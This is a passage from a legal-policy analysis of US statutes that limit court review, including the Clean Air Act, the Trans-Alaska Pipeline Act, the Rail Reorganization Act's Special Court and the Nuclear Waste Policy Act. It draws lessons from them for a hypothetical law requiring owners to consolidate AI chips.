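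Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but doubted that a 30-day deadline combined with the bar was consistent with due process, an issue the company had not raised. He thought that many affected people would have had too little time even with proper notice, and that it was unrealistic to expect small contractors across the country to read the Federal Register. He also suggested that *Yakus* might have depended on the wartime emergency.

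Congress had already extended the deadline to 60 days by the time Powell wrote. The extra month helps a company whose lawyers read the Federal Register, but not a contractor who has never read it. Still, American law normally treats publication there as notice to everyone. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held Idaho wheat farmers to a published insurance regulation they had not known about. But that case concerned an insurance claim, whereas Powell was writing about a criminal prosecution, where presuming knowledge is harder to defend.

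The Supreme Court gave his view some support in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), in which two men charged with re-entering the country after deportation argued that their deportation hearing had been unfair. The Court held that when an agency's order is an element of a crime, the defendant must have had some meaningful chance of judicial review. In a footnote it distinguished *Yakus* as a wartime case about a regulation, and stressed that the meat dealers could have gone to another court. A chip owner could use both distinctions, but the government would say that being able to petition the court of appeals within 60 days is a meaningful chance of review.

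More recent doubts have come from junk-fax disputes involving the Hobbs Act, a 1950 law that gives the courts of appeals exclusive power "to determine the validity" of certain agency orders if someone petitions within 60 days. Unlike the Clean Air Act, it does not mention enforcement proceedings. In *PDR Network v. Carlton & Harris Chiropractic* (2019), a West Virginia chiropractor sued a publisher over a 2013 fax offering a free e-book. The chiropractor relied on a 2006 order of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the question was whether the publisher could still argue that the FCC had misread the law. Five justices sent the case back without answering that question, asking the lower court to consider, among other things, whether the publisher had had an adequate opportunity to challenge the order earlier.

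Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the other four, would have let the publisher make its argument. He wrote that it would be wasteful to expect everyone who might one day be affected by an order to challenge it in advance. Six years later he wrote the majority opinion in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (20 June 2025), a 6–3 Supreme Court decision. This time the chiropractor objected to an FCC interpretation, which excluded faxes received through online services and had wiped out most of the chiropractor's class action. The lower courts had thought they were bound by that interpretation.

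Under Kavanaugh's default rule, a district court hearing an enforcement case must decide for itself whether the agency has read the statute correctly, unless Congress expressly provides otherwise. The rule covers private suits like the chiropractor's. Kavanaugh gave pollution statutes as examples of express exceptions. The solid-waste law repeats the Clean Air Act's bar word for word but allows 90 days to file (*42 USC 6976*). The toxic-substances law, by contrast, sends challenges to the courts of appeals except those made in an enforcement proceeding (*15 USC 2618*).

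Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the words "exclusive" and "determine the validity" already kept district courts out. She warned that businesses could no longer rely on an agency order that had survived its 60 days. The majority's rule gives up some certainty, which would matter to a government planning a 120-day programme, but the remedy is easy to draft. After *McLaughlin*, a chip statute that merely made one court's jurisdiction exclusive would probably leave owners free to attack the government's reading of the law when prosecuted, while one that copied the Clean Air Act's sentence probably would not. The justices did not have to decide whether such a sentence always satisfies due process, so Powell's question is still open.

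### A chip owner who never saw the notice

Suppose Congress copied section 307(b) into a chip statute, and the Commerce Department then published a regulation defining a covered cluster. Suppose also that a small visual-effects studio owns three eight-chip H100 servers, and nobody there reads the Federal Register. Under the draft agreement's staged schedule, authorities might not reach a cluster of that size until the second year, long after the deadline for challenging the regulation.

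The department then orders the studio to hand over its servers. The order is a new action, so the studio has 60 days to petition against it. It could argue that the department miscounted its chips or treated two separate systems as one. It probably could not argue that the definition was unlawful, because the deadline for that challenge passed 60 days after the definition was published. *Corner Post* would not help, because it concerned the general six-year deadline, and the 60 days under section 307(b) run from publication.

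The exception for later grounds might help a firm that bought its seventeenth H100 after the deadline. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit let home builders and oilseed processors challenge decades-old pollution-permit rules because new greenhouse-gas rules had only just made the permit rules apply to their members. The firm could likewise argue that its grounds had only just arisen. The studio owned its servers from the start, so it would have to ask for equitable tolling, which judges do not grant for every deadline.

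If the studio missed the second deadline too and kept its servers, the enforcement bar would apply in full, so a judge could decide whether it had disobeyed the order but not whether the order was lawful. The studio would rely on Powell's doubt, but its case would be weaker than Adamo Wrecking's because the department had sent it an order by name. Its complaint about the regulation would be stronger, since its only notice of the regulation was publication.

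Congress could remove most of that problem by starting each owner's filing period when an official delivers the order, and by letting the owner contest the underlying regulation in the same petition. The government would then face more challenges to its definitions, including some in the second year of the programme. It could accept this more easily if the servers stayed sealed while the court considered the petition.

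## 1973: the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Act and the end of a lawsuit

Congress wrote section 307(b) of the Clean Air Act for rules that EPA had not yet made. In November 1973, Congress limited court review of a single project, an oil pipeline across Alaska that environmental groups had held up in court since 1970. The Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act ordered the government to issue the permits and left opponents few grounds to sue. The Interior Department issued the permits 68 days later.

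### Three years in court

In 1968 oil companies found the largest oil field in North America at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast. They planned a 789-mile pipeline to the southern port of Valdez. About 641 miles of it would cross federal land, so they needed permits from the Interior Department. But the Mineral Leasing Act of 1920 limited the strip of land for a pipeline to the width of the pipe plus 25 feet on either side, or 54 feet in this case. The builders wanted at least 46 feet more for their machinery. After a government task force pointed out the limit, the companies applied for a 54-foot strip and asked for the rest through separate "special land use permits".

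The Wilderness Society, Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Defense Fund sued the department on 26 March 1970. They argued that the extra permits broke the width limit. They also relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since that January, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. On 23 April Judge George Hart, of the federal district court in Washington, blocked the permits with a preliminary injunction.

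The department published a nine-volume study in March 1972, and Hart lifted the injunction that August. The groups appealed. The full D.C. Circuit reversed him in *Wilderness Society v. C B Morton* (1973) on the width limit alone and barred the permit until Congress changed the law. That was enough to stop the project, so the majority declined to decide whether the study satisfied NEPA. Three judges thought it did. In April 1973, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

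After three years, the courts had settled the width question but not the larger one about the environmental study. As Taylor (1978) points out in *NEPA Pre-emption Legislation*, Congress could not have ended the dispute by widening the strip, because the groups would have gone back to court over the study. Pipeline supporters could see that the suits might last for years, according to Eye on the Arctic's *What environmentalists won by losing the Trans-Alaska Pipeline battle* (2017). One of them, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, proposed an amendment to rule out further NEPA litigation, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 49–49 tie in the Senate to pass it.

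People involved in the case disagreed about how much of the delay the suit had caused. Judge Malcolm Wilkey blamed it for three and a half years and at least $637 million in extra costs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Attorneys' Fees Granted to Environmentalists in Alaska Pipeline Litigation* (1974). He was dissenting from a decision to award the groups part of their legal fees, which the Supreme Court overturned in *Alyeska Pipeline Service Company v. The Wilderness Society* (1975). At the Supreme Court hearing, the groups' lawyer, Dennis Flannery, replied that the companies could have asked Congress to change the width limit as early as 1970. In 1972 he had asked for a quick ruling on the width limit alone, and the companies had opposed him.

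Wilkey's figure probably overstates the groups' responsibility, since the department needed until March 1972 to finish a study that NEPA required anyway. Flannery also said the extra time had led to a safer pipeline. The companies first planned to bury about 95 per cent of the overland pipe, but by 1975 they planned to raise some 55 per cent of it above ground, because hot oil in a buried pipe can thaw frozen soil and make it slump. The companies' lawyer answered that government engineers had known about this danger before anyone sued.

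### What section 203 did

The Act became law on 16 November 1973. In section 203, reproduced in the U.S. Code, Congress ordered the Interior Secretary and other officials to issue every permit needed for the pipeline that the 1972 study described. It let them waive any procedural requirement that hindered this. Another part of the Act dealt with the width limit.

Subsection (d) contains the exclusive-review provision:

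- Officials had to do nothing more under NEPA before they issued the permits.
- Opponents could still claim that section 203 was invalid, that an official's action would violate constitutional rights, or that it went beyond the authority Congress had given in the Act. They could bring no other claim against the permits.
- They had 60 days from enactment to challenge section 203 itself and 60 days from an official's action to challenge that action.
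- They had to file in a federal district court. No state court could hear the claims, even in a case that had begun before the Act.
- The judge could not block a permit except as part of a final judgment.
- Only the Supreme Court could review what the district judge decided.

The clause had no enforcement bar, and it hardly needed one, because section 203 gave orders only to officials.

Congress sent cases straight from the district court to the Supreme Court, bypassing the court of appeals that had just stopped the project. Judge George MacKinnon, who had wanted the D.C. Circuit to decide the NEPA question, took this as a sign that Congress no longer trusted his court with the case. His reading may be too harsh, since he was a dissenter with a grievance and skipping a layer of appeal also saves time.

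However, Congress did not name a single trial court. In 1971 a judge had refused to move the groups' suit from Washington to Alaska, and after 1973 a new challenger could still have sued in either place. Two challengers could have received opposite rulings in the two districts, which only the Supreme Court could have reconciled. That risk was small for one pipeline with one set of permits, but it would be much larger for chip consolidation orders, which would go to owners all over the country.

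The limit on interim relief was also narrow, because it covered only injunctions "against the issuance" of a permit. A challenger could have argued that a judge could still stop construction once the department had issued the permits. A chip statute with the same wording would invite the same argument, since an owner cares more about when officials collect the servers than when they sign the order. To rule it out, the drafters would also have to forbid injunctions against carrying out the order.

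### The text a drafter would copy today

Congress has since removed two parts of the clause. One, a sentence in the 1973 version, required the district judge to hear the case at the earliest possible date, put it ahead of everything else on the docket and speed it up "in every way". Congress deleted it in 1984, when it removed similar commands from many statutes and let courts mostly decide the order in which they hear cases. Under the general rule that replaced those commands, judges must still give priority to requests for preliminary injunctions, and to other cases when there is good cause. A challenger under section 203 can't get a preliminary injunction against a permit, so whichever side wanted a fast hearing would probably have to show good cause.

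The 1973 version also let the losing side appeal directly to the Supreme Court, which had to decide the case. In 1988 Congress replaced that appeal with a petition for certiorari, and the justices deny nearly all of those, so one district judge's ruling would usually be final.

Under that rule, an owner who lost a constitutional claim over its chips might never get a second hearing. If a judge struck down a chip consolidation order, the government could not go to a court of appeals either, and would have to persuade the Supreme Court to hear the case. Copying the current text would produce a clause with no requirement that courts act quickly and no right of appeal, which neither side is likely to want.

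### Whether anyone sued again

The period for challenging section 203 itself ended on 15 January 1974. The department issued the permits eight days later, according to Taylor, so anyone who objected to the permits had until 24 March to challenge them.

The three groups did not go back to court. Flannery told the justices in January 1975 that there had been "no further dispute" and that the pipeline was being built. If anyone else sued within the 60 days, there is little record of the case, and it did not stop the work. Crews began building a supply road in the spring of 1974 and laid the first pipe in March 1975. Oil entered the pipeline on 20 June 1977.

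### Approving the pipeline and limiting review of it

Congress approved the pipeline by ordering officials to issue the permits and changing the laws that stood in the way. Separately, in the review clause, it restricted who could challenge the permits and where. The result therefore can't be credited to the review clause alone.

If Congress had enacted only the review clause, the permit for construction space would still have broken the 1920 width limit. The clause allows few claims, but one is that an official exceeded his authority. The groups could probably have sued in a district court within 60 days and won again on the same ground.

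If Congress had enacted only the approval, opponents would have lost the width argument. They would also have lost the NEPA argument, because Congress had told officials to proceed without further environmental study. They could still have argued that the permits departed from the project described in 1972, or that the Act was unconstitutional. A judge could have granted an injunction while considering those claims, but they were much weaker than the two the approval eliminated. The approval seems to have removed most of the legal risk to the project, and the review clause protected it against the remaining claims.

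In the fee dispute, the majority thought that Congress, by approving the pipeline, had found the environmental study good enough, while the dissenters thought that Congress had exempted the pipeline from NEPA. Either way, the courts had nothing left to decide about the study. Taylor called this kind of law "pre-emption legislation" and urged Congress to use it for major projects before anyone sued, since by 1973 the litigation had already delayed the pipeline for years.

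One commentator at the time called the Act unconstitutional because it took away particular environmental groups' right to sue on certain issues. Taylor replied that Congress may change its own statutes and has power over public land. That is a good answer for the pipeline, where the groups were relying on rights Congress had created three years earlier, but a poor one for a chip owner, whose land and servers are private. The owner's best claims would come from the Fifth Amendment, so Congress couldn't repeal them, and a clause modelled on section 203 would leave them in place.

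### Two gas pipeline laws that named the court

Prudhoe Bay also held North America's largest proven reserve of natural gas, and by 1976 three groups of companies had proposed pipelines to carry it south. Congress wanted to avoid a repeat of the oil dispute. Under the Alaska Natural Gas Transportation Act of 1976, the Federal Power Commission (the agency that then licensed interstate gas pipelines) would recommend a route, the President would choose one, and Congress would approve or reject the choice within 60 days. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Transporting North Slope Gas to Market* (1977), if Congress approved the choice, no court could consider whether the environmental study was adequate.

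This time Congress did name one court, the D.C. Circuit, which it called a "Special Court" for the purpose. It named the same court in the Alaska Natural Gas Pipeline Act of 2004, which offered companies another legal route to a gas line. The review clauses of the 1976 law and the 2004 law, as they now stand in the U.S. Code, compare with the oil clause like this:

| | Oil, 1973 | Gas, 1976 | Gas, 2004 |
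|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Any federal district court | D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
| Deadline | 60 days | 60 days, or longer if the challenger could not have known of the action | 60 days |
| Claims that survive | Constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their authority | The same, plus claims that officials fell "short of statutory right" | Any challenge, including claims under environmental laws |
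| Interim relief | None against issuing a permit before final judgment | No special rule | No special rule |
| Duty to hurry | Congress removed it in 1984 | Congress removed a 90-day limit in 1984 and added a duty to expedite in 2004 | The court must expedite |

The 1976 clause is more lenient toward a challenger who did not hear about a decision in time, the problem the visual-effects studio had under the Clean Air Act. Unlike section 203, the 2004 clause lets opponents raise nearly any objection, but they must do so quickly and in one court. In 2009 Congress extended it to decisions under other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, so that opponents could not sue over other permits elsewhere.

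Some evidence suggests that the 1976 clause limited which challenges the court would hear. The State of Alaska and an Alaskan energy company objected to a federal order that set the design and initial capacity of the Alaskan section. Their petitions have 1979 docket numbers, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed them on 3 January 1980 because such complaints fell outside its limited jurisdiction, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Earth Resources Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1980).

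But neither law got the gas to market. President Carter chose a route through Canada in 1977, and Congress approved it. Companies built southern parts of the system, which carry Canadian gas, but nobody built the Alaskan section, mainly because investors doubted that the gas would sell for enough to pay for it. Congress seems to have expected trouble in 2004, because it required the Energy Secretary to study whether a federal corporation should build the line if no company applied to do so within 18 months. No pipeline carries North Slope gas to the lower 48 states today.

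The oil companies had been ready to build since 1969, so they started work when Congress ended the lawsuit. The gas companies had a favourable court clause but no project worth financing. A chip programme would not need to be profitable, because the government could order owners to give up their servers. But it would need secure buildings, electricity and inspectors for the smaller clusters that have to move, and the draft agreement's staged schedule would start moving them by day 100. A ban on injunctions would not help if the buildings, power and staff weren't ready.

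### Writing the chip rules into the statute

The facilities could provoke a lawsuit much like the pipeline's. If the government built or approved a large data centre to hold consolidated chips, neighbours might sue over its power and water use, mostly under environmental statutes. Congress could approve named sites in advance and limit review of their permits, as it did in 1973 and more recently for the Mountain Valley gas pipeline in Appalachia. Section 203 is a better model for these suits than for any others a chip programme might face.

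For the owners, Congress could decide more in the statute and leave less to the Commerce Department. It could define a covered cluster as anything more powerful than 16 H100s. Courts don't review Acts of Congress for arbitrariness under the APA, so nobody could challenge the definition on that ground. Congress could also list the few clusters of more than 10,000 H100s and order monitoring at each one. Naming companies might prompt the objection that Congress was punishing them without a trial, though monitoring is easier to defend against that charge than confiscation.

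The method works only for facts that Congress knows in advance. Congress could not list the clusters of 16 to 100 chips, because authorities would still have to find them, and an owner could claim that officials had miscounted. Approval by statute is also slow when it comes after a defeat in court. Even with an energy shortage looming, Congress took nine months to respond to the D.C. Circuit's 1973 ruling, more than twice the 120 days in the draft agreement.

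A fixed definition would also be hard to change. If the coalition lowered its threshold to eight H100s in an emergency, the United States could not apply the new limit until Congress passed another law. Congress could avoid that by letting the Commerce Department adjust the number, but then owners could challenge the department's regulation in court.

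## 1973 to 1981: a Special Court moves private railroads into Conrail

The Regional Rail Reorganization Act became law on 2 January 1974, seven weeks after Congress approved the oil pipeline. It is probably the American statute most like a chip consolidation order. The pipeline crossed mostly federal land, but the new act applied to private property. It required bankrupt railroads in the Northeast and Midwest to hand over the tracks, yards and trains that government planners selected, mostly to a new company called Conrail. A single Special Court had to order the transfer first and decide on a fair price later.

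### Owners who wanted to close the lines

Eight major railroads in the region had gone bankrupt. The largest, Penn Central, was formed by a merger in 1968 and went bankrupt two years later. More than a fifth of the freight cars loaded in the United States passed over its 20,000 miles of track, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974). But it lost about $851 million between mid-1970 and the end of 1973.

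Penn Central was a private business, wholly owned by a holding company, and owed money to insurers, banks and other creditors. Court-appointed trustees ran the railroad while a bankruptcy judge looked for a way to pay the debts. The creditors wanted to be allowed to close lines and sell the remaining assets before further losses reduced their value. But factories across the region depended on the trains, and the bankruptcy law of the time provided no way to combine several failed railroads into one network.

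The Act created two organisations for that purpose. The United States Railway Association, a government corporation, would draw up a "final system plan" assigning properties to Conrail, profitable railroads, the passenger company Amtrak or local transport authorities. The Justice Department later described Conrail as a private company that would begin with federal help and eventually support itself. In return, the bankrupt railroads would receive Conrail stock and up to $500 million in federally guaranteed bonds. They could sell or abandon whatever the plan left out. Until the plan took effect, section 304(f) barred them from closing any line without the Association's permission, or over the reasonable objection of a state or local transport authority.

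The panel of federal judges that assigns related lawsuits to a single court also chose the Special Court's three members. It could not choose a judge who was already handling one of the region's railroad bankruptcies.

### Twenty days from certification to transfer

The text in the U.S. Congress's *Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973* (1974) sets out the transfer like this:

1. The Association adopted the plan and sent it to Congress. The plan took effect after 60 days of session unless either house voted against it (sections 207 and 208).
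2. Within 90 days of that date, the Association certified to the Special Court which properties would move and what each railroad would get for them (section 209(c)).
3. Within ten days, Conrail deposited its stock and the guaranteed bonds with the court (section 303(a)).
4. Within ten more days, the court had to order the trustees to convey the properties "forthwith" (section 303(b)(1)). No court could restrain or enjoin the transfer (section 303(b)(2)).
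5. Only then did the Special Court decide whether the exchange was fair. If a railroad had received too little, the court could reallocate the stock, order more securities or enter a judgment against Conrail. If it had received more than the Constitution required, the court had to order the excess returned (section 303(c)).
6. The losing side had five days to appeal to the Supreme Court, which had to dismiss the appeal within seven days if hearing it would hold things up (section 303(d)).

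Section 209(a) allowed even the Special Court to review the plan only on questions of value, so an owner could not argue there that the Association should have left out a particular rail yard. The wartime Emergency Court of Appeals could strike down a price ceiling, whereas the Special Court's first task was to sign the transfer order.

Because a court issued the order, trustees who refused to convey their property would have been defying a judge. A chip statute built this way would spare the Commerce Department an enforcement suit against an owner who ignored an order. The drafters could not copy the first step, the one-house veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot veto an executive decision by itself.

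Owners had one chance to object before the plan existed. Under section 207(b), each railroad's bankruptcy judge could keep it out of the scheme by finding that it could recover on its own. A judge who instead found the Act's process unfair to the railroad's creditors and owners had to dismiss the bankruptcy case. Anyone who disagreed with the judge's order had ten days to appeal to the Special Court, which had 80 days to rule and whose decision was final. The Erie Lackawanna and the Boston & Maine stayed out because their judges found they could recover on their own, although the Erie Lackawanna later joined Conrail. Three bankruptcy courts, including Penn Central's, found the process unfair.

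The Special Court heard those appeals on 27 and 28 August 1974 and reversed the findings of unfairness on 30 September. It reasoned in *In re Penn Central Transportation*, an opinion by Friendly (1974), that owners who received too little could still sue the government for money, although another court had already said they could not.

### The creditors' injunction

The exclusive-review provision covered "all judicial proceedings with respect to the final system plan". No plan existed yet in early 1974, and Penn Central's creditors and shareholder sued in ordinary district courts in Philadelphia and Washington. Three judges in Philadelphia heard the suits together.

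The owners argued that the Act took their property without just compensation, both by transferring it to Conrail, whose stock might be worth little, and by banning them from closing lines. Every month of forced operation added new debts that the estate had to pay before the old ones, which shrank the older creditors' share.

In Aldisert (1974), *Connecticut Gen. Ins. Corp. v. United States Ry. Ass'n*, the court thought it too early to rule on the transfer but accepted the second argument. The government argued that owners could bring a Tucker Act claim, a suit for money against the United States in what was then the Court of Claims. The judges concluded that Congress had ruled out such suits by capping what it would spend on the railroads. They declared the ban on closing lines unconstitutional to the extent that it forced owners to bear unlawful losses. They also barred the Association from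 certifying any plan to the Special Court, which would have stopped the transfer.

So although the programme had its own exclusive court, another court's injunction was in force against it for several months. The drafters had given the exclusive court only disputes about the plan and left challenges to the Act itself to other courts. A chip clause that covered only challenges to orders would likewise let other courts hear challenges to the statute, even before the department had issued any orders.

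### Why a claim for money saved the Act

The Supreme Court heard the case on 23 October 1974 and reversed on 16 December by seven votes to two. Lawyers often cite the decision as *Blanchette v. Connecticut General Insurance Corp.*

Justice William Brennan first had to explain why the justices could rule on a transfer that was more than a year away. Courts usually put off constitutional questions until the facts are clear. But the Act "empowers no court, including this Court, to prevent" the transfer, he wrote, and afterwards its complexity would make it irreversible in practice. The details of the plan would emerge only shortly before certification, so a later challenge would be either rushed or too late. The justices therefore treated three questions as ripe, meaning ready for decision:

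- whether owners could bring a Tucker Act claim if Conrail's securities fell short of what the Constitution required;
- whether stock could be part of the payment;
- whether ordering the transfer before valuing the property denied the owners due process.

They left the valuation method to the Special Court because nobody yet knew which properties would move to Conrail or what the stock would be worth.

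The ban on injunctions led the Court to examine the Act earlier than it might otherwise have. If a statute made the destruction of chips certain and barred judges from stopping it, chip owners could likewise argue that a court had to hear their constitutional claims before the chips were taken.

The government may take property before paying for it, but at the time of the taking there must be a "reasonable, certain and adequate provision for obtaining compensation". The Act's funds might not have met that standard. Besides the $500 million in bonds, it offered $85 million in emergency grants and $150 million for maintenance, and the Special Court could not enter a judgment against the United States. If the Act had also barred owners from suing in the Court of Claims, some might never have received the compensation the Constitution guaranteed them.

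Brennan said the Philadelphia judges should have asked whether Congress had taken away Tucker Act claims, not whether it had meant to allow them, because the claims exist unless Congress removes them. The Rail Act listed the laws it overrode, including parts of antitrust, bankruptcy and environmental law, and the Tucker Act was not among them. Where a statute is ambiguous, judges prefer the reading that keeps it constitutional. Representative Brock Adams, who had helped manage the bill in the House, told the justices at the hearing, "We did not repeal the Tucker Act."

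Yet in 1973 Adams had agreed with a colleague on the House floor that no federal court could make taxpayers pay the creditors' judgments. Many members probably thought they had voted for a fixed cost, but the ruling made the Treasury guarantee whatever the railroads proved to be worth. The Supreme Court applied the same rule in *Preseault v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1990), a case about turning disused rail lines into trails, holding that a general wish to save public money does not withdraw the right to sue the government for compensation.

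Because the owners could bring a money claim, their due-process objection failed too. Brennan noted that they wanted to dispose of their railroads sooner, not keep them. They were concerned only with fair payment, including interest, and a valuation trial before the transfer might have delayed it until it could no longer rescue the rail service.

Justice William Douglas dissented. He thought Conrail would inherit the old railroads' losses, which would make its stock "only token payment". He compared the Act to a fraudulent conveyance, a transfer that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors. He also read the Act's strict timetable as evidence that Congress had replaced the Tucker Act claim with its own procedure, and Justice Potter Stewart agreed on that point.

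### The transfer and the bill

The ruling came seven months before the Association's 26 July 1975 deadline for sending its plan to Congress, so the injunction never held up the transfer. On 5 February 1976, eight weeks before the transfer, Congress closed the gap that had let the Philadelphia court intervene. The amended clause, in the U.S. Code's *Judicial review*, gives the Special Court exclusive jurisdiction over suits to block the Act, challenges to its constitutionality and attempts to undo the transfer. The Special Court could not hear such suits before the transfer "except as the Constitution may require". To block or reverse the Association's actions, a challenger had to show "reckless or deliberate disregard" of the law. The Special Court could also halt cases in any other court except the Supreme Court.

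Congress set 12 March 1976 as the date for certifying the plan. Conrail took over on 1 April, after the full twenty days that section 303 allowed. That was about 27 months after the Act became law. Planning the network took most of that time, and the main lawsuits began and ended during the planning.

Agreeing on the price took longer. A study for Penn Central's trustees, which Douglas cited, had valued its assets at $13.6 billion if they remained a railroad and $3.5 billion if the owners sold them for other uses. The choice of valuation method could therefore change the bill by billions. Congress had also replaced the bonds with "certificates of value", government-backed securities meant to cover any gap between the value of Conrail's stock and the sum due. Under the U.S. Code's *Valuation and conveyance of rail properties*, the Special Court could now count unlawful losses from the years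 of forced operation when it set that sum.

Penn Central settled in late 1980 for about $2.1 billion, including interest, and was paid in 1981. The settlement was more than four times the $500 million in bonds that the original Act had offered all the railroads combined. Douglas had been right that the Act's own terms would not cover the debt, but the government did end up paying it, as the majority had said it would.

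Congress later had the Special Court hear suits over the sale of Conrail, under *45 USC 1105*. The court lasted until early 1997, when its remaining work went to the federal district court in Washington.

### Taking chips first and pricing them later

A chip statute could follow much of this sequence. The Commerce Department would certify a list of clusters and deposit a first payment, the court would order the transfer within days, and valuation would come later. The 1976 amendments let the Special Court release up to a quarter of the deposited compensation within 90 days of the transfer. A similar provision would help a small company that needed cash to stay open. Chips also have a market price, so valuing them should be easier than valuing a bankrupt railroad. But Congress could not settle the amount owed by writing a price per H100 into the statute. It may choose the form of compensation,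 as Brennan explained, but courts make the final decision on the amount.

AI companies would be in quite a different position from the railroads. The railroads were insolvent and already under court control, and Congress could use its power over bankruptcy to pay them in stock. An AI company is usually solvent and wants to keep its chips, so the government would probably have to pay in cash or something close to it, though it might argue that remote access to the consolidated chips counts towards the payment. Brennan's due-process reasoning would also be weaker against an owner who wanted to keep the property. It would still have some force, since American law has long let the government take title to land first and value it later, even when the landowner would rather stay.

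After the transfer of 1 April 1976, the trains kept running on the same tracks under a new owner. Chips under a consolidation order would have to leave the building, and the computing done on them would stop for at least a while. If the servers were sealed rather than destroyed, though, they might still be easier to return than a railroad that Conrail had merged into its network.

A money claim also doesn't help every owner. As Brennan noted, the Court of Claims could award compensation only for takings that Congress had authorised. An official's unauthorised seizure does not legally count as the government's own act. An owner who says that its chips fall below the statutory threshold is alleging an unauthorised seizure, and would need a court to stop the transfer or return the chips. If the statute banned every injunction and the department destroyed the chips at once, that owner could lose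 them and have no claim for their value. The 1976 exception for whatever "the Constitution may require" might let a judge intervene, but an owner with a ten-day deadline would want a clearer rule. Congress could provide one by letting the court check that the cluster is over the limit before it signs the order.

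## 1982 to 2025: the Nuclear Waste Policy Act and disputes over what its clause covers

Railroad owners had one court for disputes over the transfer and another for money claims, and the Supreme Court settled how the two fitted together before Conrail began running trains. Judges took until 2010 to settle a similar question under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act. Congress passed that law in December 1982 so that the Energy Department would bury the used, highly radioactive fuel from nuclear power plants at the plant owners' expense. Section 119 sends challenges to the courts of appeals, but the drafters left unclear which decisions it covered and how it affected suits for money.

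### What goes to the courts of appeals

Section 119, in the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of agency actions* (2019), gives the courts of appeals "original and exclusive jurisdiction", so a case has to start there. The section covers:

- final decisions of the Energy Secretary, the President or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses nuclear sites, "under this part" of the Act;
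- their failure to take a decision or action that the part requires;
- the constitutionality of what they do under the part;
- environmental impact statements, and failures to prepare them;
- shorter environmental assessments;
- research and development on waste disposal.

A petitioner may file in the D.C. Circuit or in the court of appeals for the region where it lives or has its main office, so nobody has to argue about whether a decision is national or local, as they do under the Clean Air Act. The clause removes the trial stage but doesn't send every case to the same court. Nevada fought plans to bury waste at Yucca Mountain in its home circuit, the Ninth, in the 1980s and early 1990s, and in the D.C. Circuit after 2001. Other disputes went to the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits. When petitions against one agency order reach several courts in the first ten days, a federal lottery picks one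 of those courts. Chip consolidation orders would be separate orders to separate owners, so the lottery would not combine the challenges to them.

Section 119 gives challengers 180 days to sue, three times as long as the Clean Air Act does. A person who did not know of a decision, and could not reasonably have known, gets 180 days from the time they learned or should have learned of it. Congress wrote this form of equitable tolling into the text. The extension might not help the visual-effects studio if a judge treated publication as notice. Section 119 does not limit interim relief and has no enforcement bar.

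### The words "under this part"

Section 119 is in Part A of the Act, which deals with choosing and licensing a burial site. Section 302, which sets out what plant owners pay, is among miscellaneous provisions that have no review clause of their own.

General Electric Uranium Management Corporation owned used fuel that had produced little electricity for its weight. In April 1983 the Energy Department set a one-time charge, based partly on weight, that would cost the company about three times the industry average per unit of electricity. The company sued in federal district court in Washington that October and petitioned the D.C. Circuit as a precaution. The district judge decided he could hear the case and upheld the charge. In 1984 another judge on the same court, Louis Oberdorfer, refused to hear a dispute over the fee for newer fuel because he thought it belonged in the court of appeals.

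The D.C. Circuit agreed with Oberdorfer. In *General Electric Uranium Management Corporation v. United States Department of Energy* (1985), Judge Edwards found it "inconceivable" that Congress would send nearly every question about waste disposal to the courts of appeals but leave out the fees. Part A listed a fund financed by those fees among its purposes. An early bill had put the review clause and the fee rules in the same section, and nobody had explained why they were later separated. Edwards also relied on a general preference for the court of appeals in unclear cases, because a district court's ruling would be appealed there anyway. The panel threw out the district judge's decision and then upheld the charge.

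Other circuits followed Edwards's reading, though the Ninth Circuit added in 2001 that the clause covers a decision under another part of the Act only if the decision relates to Part A's purposes. The reading makes sense of the Act, but the company still had to file in two courts because a section had been moved during drafting. A chip bill would probably go through several committees and many amendments too. A clause that covered decisions "under this Act" would still work if the sections moved.

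### A money suit against another court's order

Under section 302, a power company could not get or renew a reactor licence unless it signed a waste contract with the Energy Department or was negotiating one. The companies paid fees, and the department had to start taking their waste by 31 January 1998. By 2010 the companies were paying about $750 million a year, but the department had not taken any waste.

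In 1994 the department announced its preliminary view that it had no duty to start taking waste in 1998 if it had no site ready. Power companies petitioned the D.C. Circuit at once, and the court dismissed the case as premature. They filed again after the department made its position final in May 1995, and in 1996 the court held that the duty was unconditional. The department then told the companies that it would miss the date anyway.

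In 1997 the D.C. Circuit refused to order the department to take the waste, because the companies could seek money under their contracts. But it issued a writ of mandamus, an order that makes officials carry out a legal duty. The writ barred the department from treating the lack of a site as one of the "unavoidable delays" that the contracts excused.

Nebraska Public Power District, a utility, sued for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, the successor to the Court of Claims. In *Nebraska Public Power District v. United States* (2006), Judge Francis Allegra held that the D.C. Circuit's writ was void. He reasoned that section 119 did not reach section 302, that the government had not consented to the earlier suit, and that the writ intruded on his own court's power over contracts. Another judge of his court had made the opposite mistake, holding that section 119 prevented power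 companies from suing for breach of contract over the 1998 deadline. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, had corrected that ruling earlier in 2006.

In January 2010 the full Federal Circuit reversed Allegra by eleven votes to one. Judge Bryson's opinion in *Nebraska Public Power District v. United States* (2010) held that a court of appeals may decide what the statute requires, and that its answer binds the parties in the contract suit. The Court of Federal Claims decides whether the government broke the contract and what it owes.

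In the General Electric case, the Energy Department had argued that section 119 covered section 302. Now that it disliked the D.C. Circuit's answer, the government argued the opposite. It also claimed that the power companies had filed too late, apparently because the 180 days should have started with the 1983 contract rule. Bryson replied that in 1983 the department had assured the companies that it would keep to the date. Under the government's theory, the filing deadline had passed about a decade before the companies' 1994 petition, even though that petition was premature.

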